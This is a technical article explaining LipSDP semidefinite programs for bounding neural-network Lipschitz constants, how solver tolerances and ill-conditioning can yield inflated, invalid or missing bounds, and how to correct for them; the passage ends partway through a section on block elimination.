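# Numerical instability in semidefinite programs for neural-network Lipschitz bounds

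## Lipschitz bounds and the semidefinite program behind them

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 5, any two inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.5 apart. Researchers use the constant to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer, and control engineers use it to bound the gain of a network that controls a machine. Computing it exactly is feasible only for small networks, so in practice people compute an upper bound. The tightest bounds computable in polynomial time come from semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalue.

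Solvers for these programs work in floating-point arithmetic and stop at a finite tolerance. The resulting errors hardly matter for small networks. For deep or wide ones, they can make the bound needlessly large or smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, and sometimes the solver returns no bound at all. This sensitivity is called numerical instability, and most of it comes from the structure of the program itself.

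### What the constant certifies

Write $\|v\|$ for the Euclidean length of a vector $v$. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ with

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, y.$$

A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If someone shifts the input by a distance $r$, the vector of scores moves by at most $Lr$, and the gap between two scores shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$. (The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the worst possible move lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount.) So the answer cannot change inside the certified radius

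$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves this condition and introduces LipSDP, the standard semidefinite program for Lipschitz bounds. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) had already used the same idea in a training method. The method adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every score except the correct one, which pushes the network to classify correctly everywhere within distance $c$ of each training input.

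A margin of 2 certifies a radius of about 0.14 when $L = 10$, but only 0.00014 when $L = 10{,}000$. As the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, a large margin means little by itself, because an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-constrained one and lose it over a far shorter distance.

The certified radius has $L$ in its denominator, so an upper bound on $L$ gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid. An underestimate gives a radius that is too large, and an attacker may then find a misclassified input inside the supposedly safe ball. Sampling inputs and measuring how fast the output changes can only give lower bounds on $L$, so it is not a safe way to compute the radius.

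### Why people settle for a bound

Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases, and the activation function $\phi$ acts on each hidden neuron separately. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on (slope 1) or off (slope 0), and for a given on-off pattern the network is just a linear map $W_2DW_1$, with the pattern on the diagonal of $D$. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of these maps, the spectral norm being the most by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The trouble is the number of patterns. Fifty neurons can have more than $10^{15}$ of them.

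Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. They start from the known NP-hard problem of maximising $\sum_i (h_i^\top\sigma)^2$ for given vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, over vectors $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1. They then build a network whose first weight matrix has the $h_i$ as its columns and whose single output is the sum of the hidden neurons. Under the on-off pattern $\sigma$, the gradient of that network has entries $h_i^\top\sigma$, so its squared length equals the sum in the original problem. That sum is convex in $\sigma$, so it reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner, where every entry is 0 or 1, the two slopes of ReLU. A fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

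Approximating the Lipschitz constant is no easier in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, linked the problem to finding large independent sets in graphs, which is among the hardest problems to approximate. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks, in the Euclidean norm as well as the others. Unless P = NP, every upper bound computable in polynomial time, including those from semidefinite programs, must therefore be very loose on some networks.

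The simplest upper bound multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. It rests on the composition rule, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in two lines: if one function stretches distances by at most $a$ and the next by at most $b$, the two in sequence stretch them by at most $ab$. Activations with slope at most 1 contribute a factor of 1, which leaves

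$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_N\|.$$

This norm-product bound is easy to compute. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound".

The norm-product bound can be very loose. It is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and activations can only partly align these directions. Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks on two-dimensional data, where a grid search finds the true constant quite accurately. With four layers, the bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17.1, so the bound was too large by a factor of about 1,100. They also analysed an idealised case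 in which each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, and found that each activation layer adds a factor of about $\pi$ to the overestimate.

### From slopes to a matrix inequality

LipSDP gives a better bound because it uses more of what is known about activations. Explaining how requires two definitions. A symmetric matrix $X$ is positive semidefinite, written $X \succeq 0$, if $v^\top Xv \ge 0$ for every vector $v$, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalues. It is positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive. A two-by-two symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant are at least zero.

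In a semidefinite program (SDP) one looks for numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ that minimise or maximise a linear objective subject to

$$A_0+x_1A_1+\dots+x_kA_k \succeq 0,$$

where the $A_i$ are fixed symmetric matrices. The allowed points form a convex set, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

The other ingredient is slope restriction. An activation function is slope-restricted between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if every chord of its graph has a slope in that range. For ReLU and tanh, the range is 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope also stays within this range but never exceeds 1/4. Luo and colleagues correct earlier work that gave its upper limit as 1.

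Suppose that a neuron's input changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta z$. With slopes between 0 and 1, $\Delta z$ must lie between 0 and $\Delta v$, and therefore

$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v-\Delta z) \ge 0.$$

For a general slope range $[\alpha,\beta]$, the inequality is $(\Delta z-\alpha\Delta v)(\beta\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge 0$. A plain Lipschitz condition on the activation would give only $|\Delta z|\le|\Delta v|$, which also allows the output to fall when the input rises. LipSDP improves on the norm-product bound by ruling out this case, which the norm-product bound allows.

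Now take the network with one hidden layer and two arbitrary inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The biases cancel, so the inputs to the hidden neurons differ by $W_1\Delta x$. Give each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, multiply its slope inequality by it, and add the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, this gives

$$\Delta z^\top\Lambda W_1\Delta x-\Delta z^\top\Lambda\Delta z \ge 0.$$

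The output changes by $W_2\Delta z$. To prove a Lipschitz bound $L$, one has to show that $\|W_2\Delta z\|^2 \le L^2\|\Delta x\|^2$. With $F = 1/L^2$ that is the same as $\|\Delta x\|^2-F\|W_2\Delta z\|^2 \ge 0$. It is enough to show that this expression is at least as large as the sum of slope terms, which is never negative:

$$\|\Delta x\|^2-F\|W_2\Delta z\|^2 \;\ge\; \Delta z^\top\Lambda W_1\Delta x-\Delta z^\top\Lambda\Delta z.$$

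Demand this for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, whether or not the network could produce them, and move everything to the left. What remains is a quadratic form in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, and it is never negative exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite:

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -\tfrac12 W_1^\top\Lambda \\ -\tfrac12\Lambda W_1 & \Lambda-F\,W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

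The matrix is linear in $F$ and in the multipliers, so maximising $F$ is an SDP, and the bound is $L = 1/\sqrt{F}$. After rescaling, this is Fazlyab and colleagues' theorem for one hidden layer. Any multipliers and $F$ that satisfy the inequality form a certificate, meaning that they prove the corresponding bound, even if another choice would give a tighter one.

The matrix does not include the biases, which help determine which on-off patterns can occur, and LipSDP lets every neuron's slope take any value in its range. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, distinguish the true constant from a "formal" one, the largest value over all combinations of slopes, including those no input can produce. LipSDP bounds the formal constant, which can exceed the true one. For one hidden layer and a single output, Wang and colleagues show that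 a natural SDP relaxation overestimates the formal constant by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25, and that LipSDP is the dual of that relaxation. The relaxation looseness is the whole gap between LipSDP's exact optimum and the true constant, and a more accurate solver does not reduce it.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output: $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. Its Lipschitz constant is plainly $|w_1w_2|$. The matrix inequality becomes

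$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 w_1\lambda \\ -\tfrac12 w_1\lambda & \lambda-F\,w_2^2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The determinant must be at least zero, which means

$$F \le \frac{1}{w_2^2}\left(\lambda-\frac{w_1^2\lambda^2}{4}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is a downward parabola in $\lambda$. It peaks at $\lambda = 2/w_1^2$ with the value $1/w_1^2$, so the best $F$ is $1/(w_1w_2)^2$ and the bound $L = |w_1w_2|$ is tight.

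With $w_1 = w_2 = 100$ the optimum is $\lambda = 0.0002$ and $F = 10^{-8}$, and the bound is $L = 10{,}000$. The matrix at that point is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.01 \\ -0.01 & 0.0001 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has determinant zero, so its eigenvalues are exactly 0 and 1.0001. A zero eigenvalue appears at the optimum of any such program, where the matrix must lie on the boundary of the positive semidefinite set, since otherwise one could still raise $F$ a little.

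### More layers

For a deeper network the argument is the same, with one sum of slope terms per hidden layer. If the network has $N$ weight matrices, and so $N-1$ hidden layers with multiplier matrices $\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_{N-1}$, the program is to maximise $F$ subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -\tfrac12W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & & \\ -\tfrac12\Lambda_1W_1 & \Lambda_1 & \ddots & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & -\tfrac12W_{N-1}^\top\Lambda_{N-1} \\ & & -\tfrac12\Lambda_{N-1}W_{N-1} & \Lambda_{N-1}-F\,W_N^\top W_N \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

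The matrix is zero outside its three diagonals of blocks because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) uses the same form but requires the matrix to be positive definite, so its bound can approach the optimum but not reach it. The matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron, so a network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons gives a matrix with 1,284 rows.

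Many papers minimise $\gamma = L^2$ instead. In Syed and Hu's version, the last block of the matrix is $\gamma I$, the output weights are beside it, and the hidden layers have diagonal blocks $2\Lambda_k$. Eliminating the $\gamma I$ block recovers the matrix above, with $F = 1/\gamma$ and multipliers twice the size of theirs. The two programs give the same bound in exact arithmetic, but the numbers in them differ greatly in size. For the two-weight network, the optimal value is $F = 10^{-8}$ in one program and $\gamma = 10^8$ in the other.

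Syed and Hu also point out that the norm-product bound is a certificate for this program. In their scaling, it corresponds to $\Lambda_k = I/(\|W_1\|^2\cdots\|W_k\|^2)$ and $\gamma = (\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_N\|)^2$. The exact optimum of LipSDP therefore never gives a looser bound than the norm product. If a solver returns a larger bound, the error is in the computation.

### One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

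Fazlyab and colleagues proposed versions of LipSDP that differ in their number of multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron has a separate multiplier for every hidden neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, so that $\Lambda_i = \lambda_iI$, which makes the program smaller and the bound looser. For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, their solver took 735 seconds with LipSDP-Neuron and 473 seconds with LipSDP-Layer.

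The loss in accuracy can be large. Suppose a network consists of two separate paths, each with one input, one ReLU neuron and one output. The input and output weights are 10 and 1 on the first path, and 1 and 10 on the second. The true constant is 10. With a multiplier per neuron, the optimal values are $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 2$, and the bound is exactly 10. If the neurons must share one multiplier, the best value is $\lambda = 4/101$, which gives a bound of 50.5, compared with 100 for the norm product.

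The 2019 paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, a version that coupled pairs of neurons and was supposed to give the tightest bounds, but it is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample, a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine over half a period and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The coupled program allows arbitrarily small bounds for this network. The error is the assumption that the slope condition also holds between different neurons. For example, the input to one ReLU neuron can rise by 1.5 without ever exceeding zero, so its output stays the same, while the input and output of another both rise by 1. The larger change in input then goes with the smaller change in output, so the "slope" between the neurons is negative. The theorem still holds for diagonal $\Lambda$, and in later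 work "LipSDP" generally refers to the neuron or layer version.

### How solvers approach the answer

An interior-point method keeps the matrix positive definite and approaches the edge of the feasible set from inside. It adds a barrier to the objective, usually a small weight $\mu$ times the logarithm of the determinant, which drops to minus infinity as an eigenvalue nears zero. For each $\mu$ the method takes a Newton step or two towards the best point, solving a system of linear equations each time, and then lowers $\mu$. For the two-weight network, the best multiplier is $2/w_1^2$ at every $\mu$, and $F$ is exactly $\mu$ below its optimal value. With both weights at 100 and $\mu = 10^{-9}$, $F = 9\times10^{-9}$ and $L \approx 10{,}541$, a valid bound about 5% too high. Nobody knows beforehand whether a program has an optimal solution or no feasible point. MOSEK's *13.3 Conic Optimization*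 gives this as the reason that MOSEK, the solver Fazlyab and colleagues used, works on an enlarged "homogeneous" problem that covers every case. Its iterates satisfy the original constraints only in the limit, to within a tolerance.

First-order methods take many quick steps instead of a few slow ones, which makes them useful when the Newton systems no longer fit in memory. *Conic Optimization via Operator Splitting and Homogeneous Self-Dual Embedding* (2013) introduced the solver SCS, which alternates between two operations. It solves a linear system so that the equations of the program hold, then projects onto the cone. For a semidefinite constraint, the projection computes the eigenvalues of a matrix and replaces the negative ones with zero. Each operation partly undoes the other, and they alternate until their results nearly agree. In the two-weight network with both weights at 100, an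 iterate with $\lambda = 0.0002$ and $F = 1.1\times10^{-8}$ gives a matrix with an eigenvalue of about $-0.00001$. The projection sets this eigenvalue to zero, but no $\lambda$ and $F$ would give the resulting matrix, so the next linear solve has to correct it. Such a method can reach the optimum from outside the feasible set. It also tends to stop at modest accuracy. On a random cone program with 4.8 million variables, SCS ran for a little over two days and came within 0.2% of the correct objective.

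## What a solver's answer proves about a network

A solver for LipSDP returns a value of $F$, the multipliers and a status such as "optimal". The status only describes how the computation ended, so the proof of a Lipschitz bound has to come from $F$ and the multipliers.

Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the resulting change in the output of hidden layer $i$, and $\Delta y$ the change in the network's output. Stack $\Delta x$ and all the $\Delta z_i$ into one long vector $u$, and call the LipSDP matrix $M$. Multiplying out gives

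$$u^\top Mu = \|\Delta x\|^2-F\,\|\Delta y\|^2-S,$$

where $S$ is the sum of the slope terms, each weighted by its neuron's multiplier. The bound then rests on four premises:

- Every neuron obeys the slope inequality $\Delta z\,(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge 0$.
- The multipliers lie in the allowed set, which here means that none is negative. With the slope inequality, this gives $S\ge 0$.
- $M$ is positive semidefinite, so $u^\top Mu\ge 0$.
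- $F$ is positive, so one can divide by it.

It follows that $\|\Delta x\|^2-F\|\Delta y\|^2\ge S\ge 0$, hence $\|\Delta y\|\le\|\Delta x\|/\sqrt F$, and $L = 1/\sqrt F$ is a valid bound.

This argument does not require $F$ to be the largest possible value, so a solver's answer can be a proof even if it is far from the optimum. An answer that violates the constraint even slightly is not a proof, however close it is to the optimum.

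Whether the slope inequality holds depends on the activation function, and the solver does not check it. The slope of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, runs from about $-0.13$ to $1.13$, contrary to Fazlyab and colleagues' statement that all activations used in deep learning have slopes in some range that starts at zero or above. If someone sets up LipSDP for slopes between 0 and 1 and applies it to a GELU network, even an exact solution does not prove a Lipschitz bound for that network.

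The proof also covers only the network whose weights are in $M$. The training method of Pauli and colleagues keeps two copies of the weights, one that fits the data and one that satisfies the matrix inequality, and pulls them together during training. The guarantee holds for the second copy, so anyone who deploys the first has to check the inequality again with those weights.

### Inflated, invalid and missing bounds

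The two-weight network with $w_1=w_2=100$ has a Lipschitz constant of 10,000, and its program has the optimum $\lambda=0.0002$, $F=10^{-8}$. Suppose a solver finds the right multiplier but stops at $F=2.5\times10^{-9}$. The matrix is then

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.01 \\ -0.01 & 0.000175 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $0.000075$, so it is positive definite and the proof holds. The bound, $L=20{,}000$, is true but twice as large as it needs to be. This inflated bound comes from an optimality gap, the distance between the returned $F$ and the best one. The gap is only $7.5\times10^{-9}$, but the inflation in $L$ depends on the ratio of the two values of $F$, and the returned value is a quarter of the optimum. A certified radius computed from this bound is safe but half as large as it could be.

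Now suppose the solver returns $F=1.5\times10^{-8}$ with the same multiplier. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.01 \\ -0.01 & 0.00005 \end{bmatrix},$$

with determinant $-0.00005$ and a smallest eigenvalue of about $-5\times10^{-5}$. The formula $1/\sqrt F$ gives $L=8{,}165$, which is false. Two positive inputs that differ by 1 show why. The hidden neuron's output changes by 100 and the network's output by 10,000, so $u=(1,100)$. The slope term is zero, and $u^\top Mu = 1-1.5\times10^{-8}\times10^8=-0.5$. The small negative eigenvalue lies almost exactly along a direction that the network really produces, and the length of $u$ magnifies it.

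A returned solution's feasibility violation is the amount by which it breaks the constraints. A bound that rests on a broken constraint is invalid, even if it happens to be true. With $F=9\times10^{-9}$ and $\lambda=0.00012$, the claimed bound of 10,541 is true, but the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so the multipliers do not prove it. If a network's Lipschitz constant is unknown, we cannot tell a true but unproven bound from a false one. The false bound of 8,165 gives a certified radius that is 22% too large.

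The point $F=0$ with all multipliers at zero is feasible in LipSDP for every network, because the matrix then has an identity block and zeros elsewhere. But the bound $1/\sqrt F$ is infinite there. A solver that returns $F=0$ or a slightly negative $F$ has given no bound, even if its status is "optimal". Because LipSDP always has this feasible point, a status of "infeasible" is always a numerical error.

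### When solvers stop

MOSEK works on LipSDP together with its dual, a companion minimisation problem whose objective is never below $F$ when both sides satisfy their constraints exactly. The difference between the two objectives therefore limits how far $F$ can be from the optimum. MOSEK accepts a solution as optimal when the constraints on both sides hold nearly enough and the difference satisfies

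$$|p-d|\;\le\;\varepsilon_g\,\max\bigl(1,\min(|p|,|d|)\bigr),$$

where $p$ and $d$ are the two objective values and $\varepsilon_g$ is the gap tolerance. (A related product of the two solutions, which would be zero at the optimum, has to meet the same limit.) For objectives above 1 the test is relative. As soon as either objective is below 1 in size, the maximum equals 1 and the test becomes absolute. MOSEK's *15.5 Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)* gives $10^{-8}$ as the default for the gap and for feasibility on each side.

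In the two-weight network, the optimal $F$ is $10^{-8}$. If the dual objective has reached its exact value, $F=2.5\times10^{-9}$ passes the gap test, and so does $F=0$. Likewise, the default test cannot distinguish the optimal $F$ from zero for any network whose best LipSDP bound is 10,000 or more. A solver's last step may well land closer to the optimum than the test requires, but a reported status of "optimal" does not guarantee this.

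In Fazlyab and colleagues' formulation, which minimises $L^2$, the optimal objective is $10^8$. The gap test is then relative and allows an error of 1 in $L^2$, which changes $L$ by only 0.00005. The gap test therefore determines the bound to many digits, but the other test accepts even $F=0$, which gives no bound.

MOSEK keeps a separate matrix variable, often called the slack, positive definite at every step. The slack equals the LipSDP matrix only when the constraints hold exactly. MOSEK's feasibility test allows each entry of the difference to be as large as the feasibility tolerance times $1+c$, where $c$ is the largest constant in the constraints. In the program for $F$, the only constants are those in the identity block, so the allowance is $2\times10^{-8}$ per entry. A positive definite slack therefore does not prove that the returned multipliers form a certificate. To check, one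 has to put them back into $M$ and examine that matrix.

Errors of $2\times10^{-8}$ are harmless in the two-weight network, where they can lower the claimed bound only to about 9,999, but they can add up in a larger matrix. In the worst case, where every entry of a matrix with 1,284 rows is off by this amount and the errors all reinforce one another, an eigenvalue can move by $2.6\times10^{-5}$.

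An unfinished run cannot be relied on to give a valid bound, even a loose one. According to MOSEK, its optimiser approaches feasibility and optimality at the same rate, so a run stopped early is very unlikely to have produced a feasible solution to either the primal or the dual problem.

If MOSEK stalls before reaching its tolerances, it multiplies them all by a fixed factor and still declares the current point optimal if it passes the looser tests. MOSEK lists the default factor as 1,000, which makes the tolerances $10^{-5}$. The gap test then can't distinguish $F$ from zero for any bound above about 316. The allowance per matrix entry rises to $2\times10^{-5}$, which is enough to accept $F=1.2\times10^{-8}$ in the two-weight network. MOSEK could therefore report the status "optimal" for a solution that gives a bound of 9,129, below the network's Lipschitz constant of 10,000.

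SCS, the first-order solver, has much looser default tolerances. The absolute and relative tolerances are both $10^{-4}$, according to CRAN's *Package 'scs'*, the manual for the solver's R interface. This is 10,000 times the optimal $F$. The invalid solution with $F=1.5\times10^{-8}$ misses the constraint by $5\times10^{-5}$ in one entry, which is within the absolute tolerance alone, so SCS can report a bound of 8,165 as solved at its default settings.

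### What "inaccurate" means

Several packages have a separate status for solutions that miss the normal tolerances. CRAN lists the exit codes of SCS as 1 for solved, 2 for solved inaccurately, and further codes for problems that look infeasible or unbounded, each in an accurate and an inaccurate version. In CVX, a modelling package for MATLAB, the user sets two precision levels. CVX reports "Solved" if the solver meets the stricter level and "Solved/Inaccurate" if it meets only the looser one. CVX also passes its own tolerances to the solver. Adamaszek (2019), in *setting mosek precision*, lists the MOSEK parameters that CVX changes and gives their value under CVX's default setting as about $1.49\times10^{-8}$, slightly looser than MOSEK's own default.

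The lower standard is looser in some solvers than in others. The interior-point solver Clarabel normally works to $10^{-8}$, but its reduced-accuracy settings allow $5\times10^{-5}$ for the gap and $10^{-4}$ for feasibility. SCS reports full success at nearly the same values, so it could label a point "solved" that Clarabel would label "inaccurate".

A solution with the "inaccurate" status can violate its constraints by a large amount. Mike (2015), a user of the Python modelling package CVXPY, compared three solvers on the same problem. Two satisfied the equality constraints to within $10^{-8}$, while SCS missed some of them by 0.2. Steven Diamond replied that SCS had returned the "inaccurate" status, meaning that it had reached only a lesser accuracy "that may be adequate". The problem did not involve neural networks, but for a Lipschitz bound, whether the accuracy is adequate depends on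 which side of the constraint the solution lies, and the status does not indicate which. For example, an "inaccurate" solution with $F=2.5\times10^{-9}$ and the right multiplier proves that $L\le20{,}000$, while a "solved" one with $F=1.5\times10^{-8}$ proves nothing as it stands.

### Correcting for a negative eigenvalue

A solution that violates the matrix inequality slightly is often still worth something. Suppose that no multiplier is negative and that the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is at least $-\varepsilon$. Then $u^\top Mu\ge-\varepsilon\|u\|^2$ for every $u$. Substituting this into the identity from the start of the argument, and using $S\ge0$, gives

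$$\|\Delta x\|^2-F\,\|\Delta y\|^2\;\ge\;-\varepsilon\Bigl(\|\Delta x\|^2+\sum_i\|\Delta z_i\|^2\Bigr).$$

The right-hand side looks as if it could be arbitrarily large, but a real network limits how far its hidden layers can move. If $L_i$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the map from the input to hidden layer $i$, then $\|\Delta z_i\|\le L_i\|\Delta x\|$. Putting this in and dividing by $F$ yields

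$$L^2\;\le\;\frac{1+\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\sum_iL_i^2\bigr)}{F}.$$

For the invalid solution of the two-weight network, $F=1.5\times10^{-8}$, $\varepsilon$ is about $5\times10^{-5}$ and $L_1=100$. The numerator is $1+5\times10^{-5}\times10{,}001\approx1.5$, so $L^2\le10^8$ and the corrected bound is 10,000, the true constant. The corrected bound is nearly tight here because the worst eigenvector of $M$ nearly coincides with $u=(1,100)$. In general, the network may be unable to produce changes in the direction of the worst eigenvector, which makes the corrected bound larger than necessary.

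The values $L_i$ can come from the norm-product bound, which for layer $i$ is $\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_i\|$. The correction then takes little computation, but it is less useful for deep networks. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm 2 and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. With ten hidden layers, the sum of the $L_i^2$ is about 1.4 million and the correction raises the bound by 0.7%. With twenty, the sum is about $1.5\times10^{12}$ and the bound grows by a factor of 121. The formula remains correct, but at this depth an eigenvalue of $-10^{-8}$ is a large violation.

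The formula requires $S\ge0$, which may fail if the solver's tolerances leave a multiplier slightly below zero. Setting that multiplier to zero and rebuilding $M$ before computing the eigenvalue fixes this. The formula also requires $-\varepsilon$ to be a true lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. An ordinary eigenvalue routine returns an approximation with rounding error, so a strict proof needs a rigorous eigenvalue check.

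The correction depends on the form of the program. The version of Fazlyab and colleagues minimises $\rho=L^2$ and requires the matrix to have no positive eigenvalue. If its largest eigenvalue is at most $\varepsilon$, the same steps give $L^2\le\rho+\varepsilon(1+\sum_iL_i^2)$, so the correction is added to the bound on $L^2$ instead of multiplying it. Because the matrices in the two versions differ in scale, an $\varepsilon$ measured in one can't be used in the formula for the other.

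### An exact solution to the wrong program

Correcting for numerical error does not prove a Lipschitz bound if the theorem behind the program is false. The theorem behind the original LipSDP-Network, which had extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, was false. Pauli and colleagues gave a counterexample small enough to work through by hand without rounding.

Their network has one input, two tanh neurons and one output:

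$$f(x)=-\tanh(-x-1)+\tanh(-x+1)-0.5.$$

In matrix form, $W_1=(-1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(-1,\,1)$. The network's output rises from about 0.02 at $x=-1.5$ to about 0.87 at $x=-0.5$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.84. The steepest slope is about 0.93.

The coupled version allows a multiplier matrix proportional to

$$T=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Choose $\Lambda=2F\,T$. Both neurons have the same input weight, so $W_1^\top T=0$ and the off-diagonal blocks of $M$ vanish. Moreover $W_2^\top W_2$ is equal to $T$, which leaves

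$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2F\,T-F\,T\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&F\,T\end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1$, $0$ and $2F$. The matrix is positive semidefinite for every positive $F$. Taking $F=10{,}000$ "proves" a Lipschitz bound of 0.01, and a larger $F$ gives a smaller bound still. The multipliers lie in the set that the 2019 theorem permits, $F$ is positive, and the matrix inequality holds exactly.

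The false step is the slope inequality between the two neurons,

$$(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)\,\bigl[(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)-(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)\bigr]\ge0,$$

where $\Delta v_1,\Delta v_2$ and $\Delta z_1,\Delta z_2$ are the changes in the two neurons' inputs and outputs. In this network $\Delta v_1=\Delta v_2$, so the left-hand side is $-(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2$. The assumption can hold only if the outputs of both neurons always change by the same amount. They do not, because the biases place the neurons at different points on the tanh curve, one often on its steep part while the other is on a flat part. Since the network's output is the difference between the two neurons plus a constant, the false assumption amounts to saying that the output never changes.

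An exact solver would find this program unbounded, which might at least make a user suspicious. In a slightly larger network, the same error can occur without that warning. Suppose the network also has a second input and a second output, joined only by a third tanh neuron with weights 0.5 and 1. The new path has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and limits $F$ to at most 4. The coupled program then has the finite optimum $F=4$ and returns a bound of exactly 0.5, while the true constant is still about 0.93. Neither a tighter tolerance nor an eigenvalue check on $M$ would reveal the error.

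Good numerical results did not reveal the error either. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all the coupling multipliers gave bounds that almost coincided with a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This closeness would indicate accuracy if the upper bound were valid. It is weaker evidence that the method is valid, because a program that can return values below the true constant may return one close to the lower bound that is not an upper bound at all.

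The theorem holds for diagonal multipliers. With these, the program for the original two-neuron network has its optimum at $F=1$, where both multipliers equal 2. This gives a Lipschitz bound of $L=1$, slightly above the true constant of 0.93 and half the norm-product bound of 2.

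## How large weights and depth make the program ill-conditioned

In the two-weight network, weights of 100 reduce the best $F$ to $10^{-8}$, the size of a solver's tolerance. In deep networks, much smaller weights reduce it to the same level, because each layer multiplies the scale of the one before it.

### Ill-conditioned programs and ill-conditioned matrices

An optimisation program is ill-conditioned if a small change in its data, or a small error in the arithmetic, can greatly change its answer. The standard measure comes from the mathematician James Renegar, and *Smoothed Analysis of Interior-Point Algorithms* explains it for linear programs. A program is ill-posed if arbitrarily small changes to its data can make it either feasible or infeasible. The distance to ill-posedness is the size of the smallest change that turns a given program into an ill-posed one. Renegar's condition number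 compares the size of the data with this distance:

$$C = \frac{\text{size of the data}}{\text{distance to the nearest ill-posed program}}.$$

The dual program has its own condition number, and the larger of the two is the one that matters. If the condition number $C$ is a million, an error of one part in a million can make the program infeasible. *On the Grassmann condition number* (2016) defines the condition number for general cones, including those used in semidefinite programs.

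In exact arithmetic, a large $C$ only slows the solver. Renegar's interior-point method for linear programs takes a number of operations proportional to $\log(C/\epsilon)$ for a relative accuracy $\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, raising $C$ from $10^3$ to $10^{18}$ multiplies the number of operations by about 2.4. In floating-point arithmetic, a large $C$ also reduces accuracy. Double precision rounds each result with a relative error of up to about $1.1\times10^{-16}$, so if $C$ is $10^{16}$ or more, rounding alone can change whether the program is feasible.

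*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* defines the condition number of a matrix as its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one, so it measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. Renegar's number reduces to the usual matrix condition number when the cones are whole spaces, as *Gordon's inequality and condition numbers in conic optimization* (2014) points out. The cones in LipSDP are not whole spaces, and the two numbers can differ greatly. For example, a layer with a single weight of 10 has a matrix condition number of 1, the best possible, but a chain of such layers gives a very ill-conditioned program.

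### Eliminating one layer at a time

To see where the small numbers come from, one can eliminate the LipSDP matrix block by block, as in ordinary Gaussian elimination. If $A$ is positive definite, then

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & B^\top \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}\succeq 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad C-BA^{-1}B^\top\succeq 0.$$

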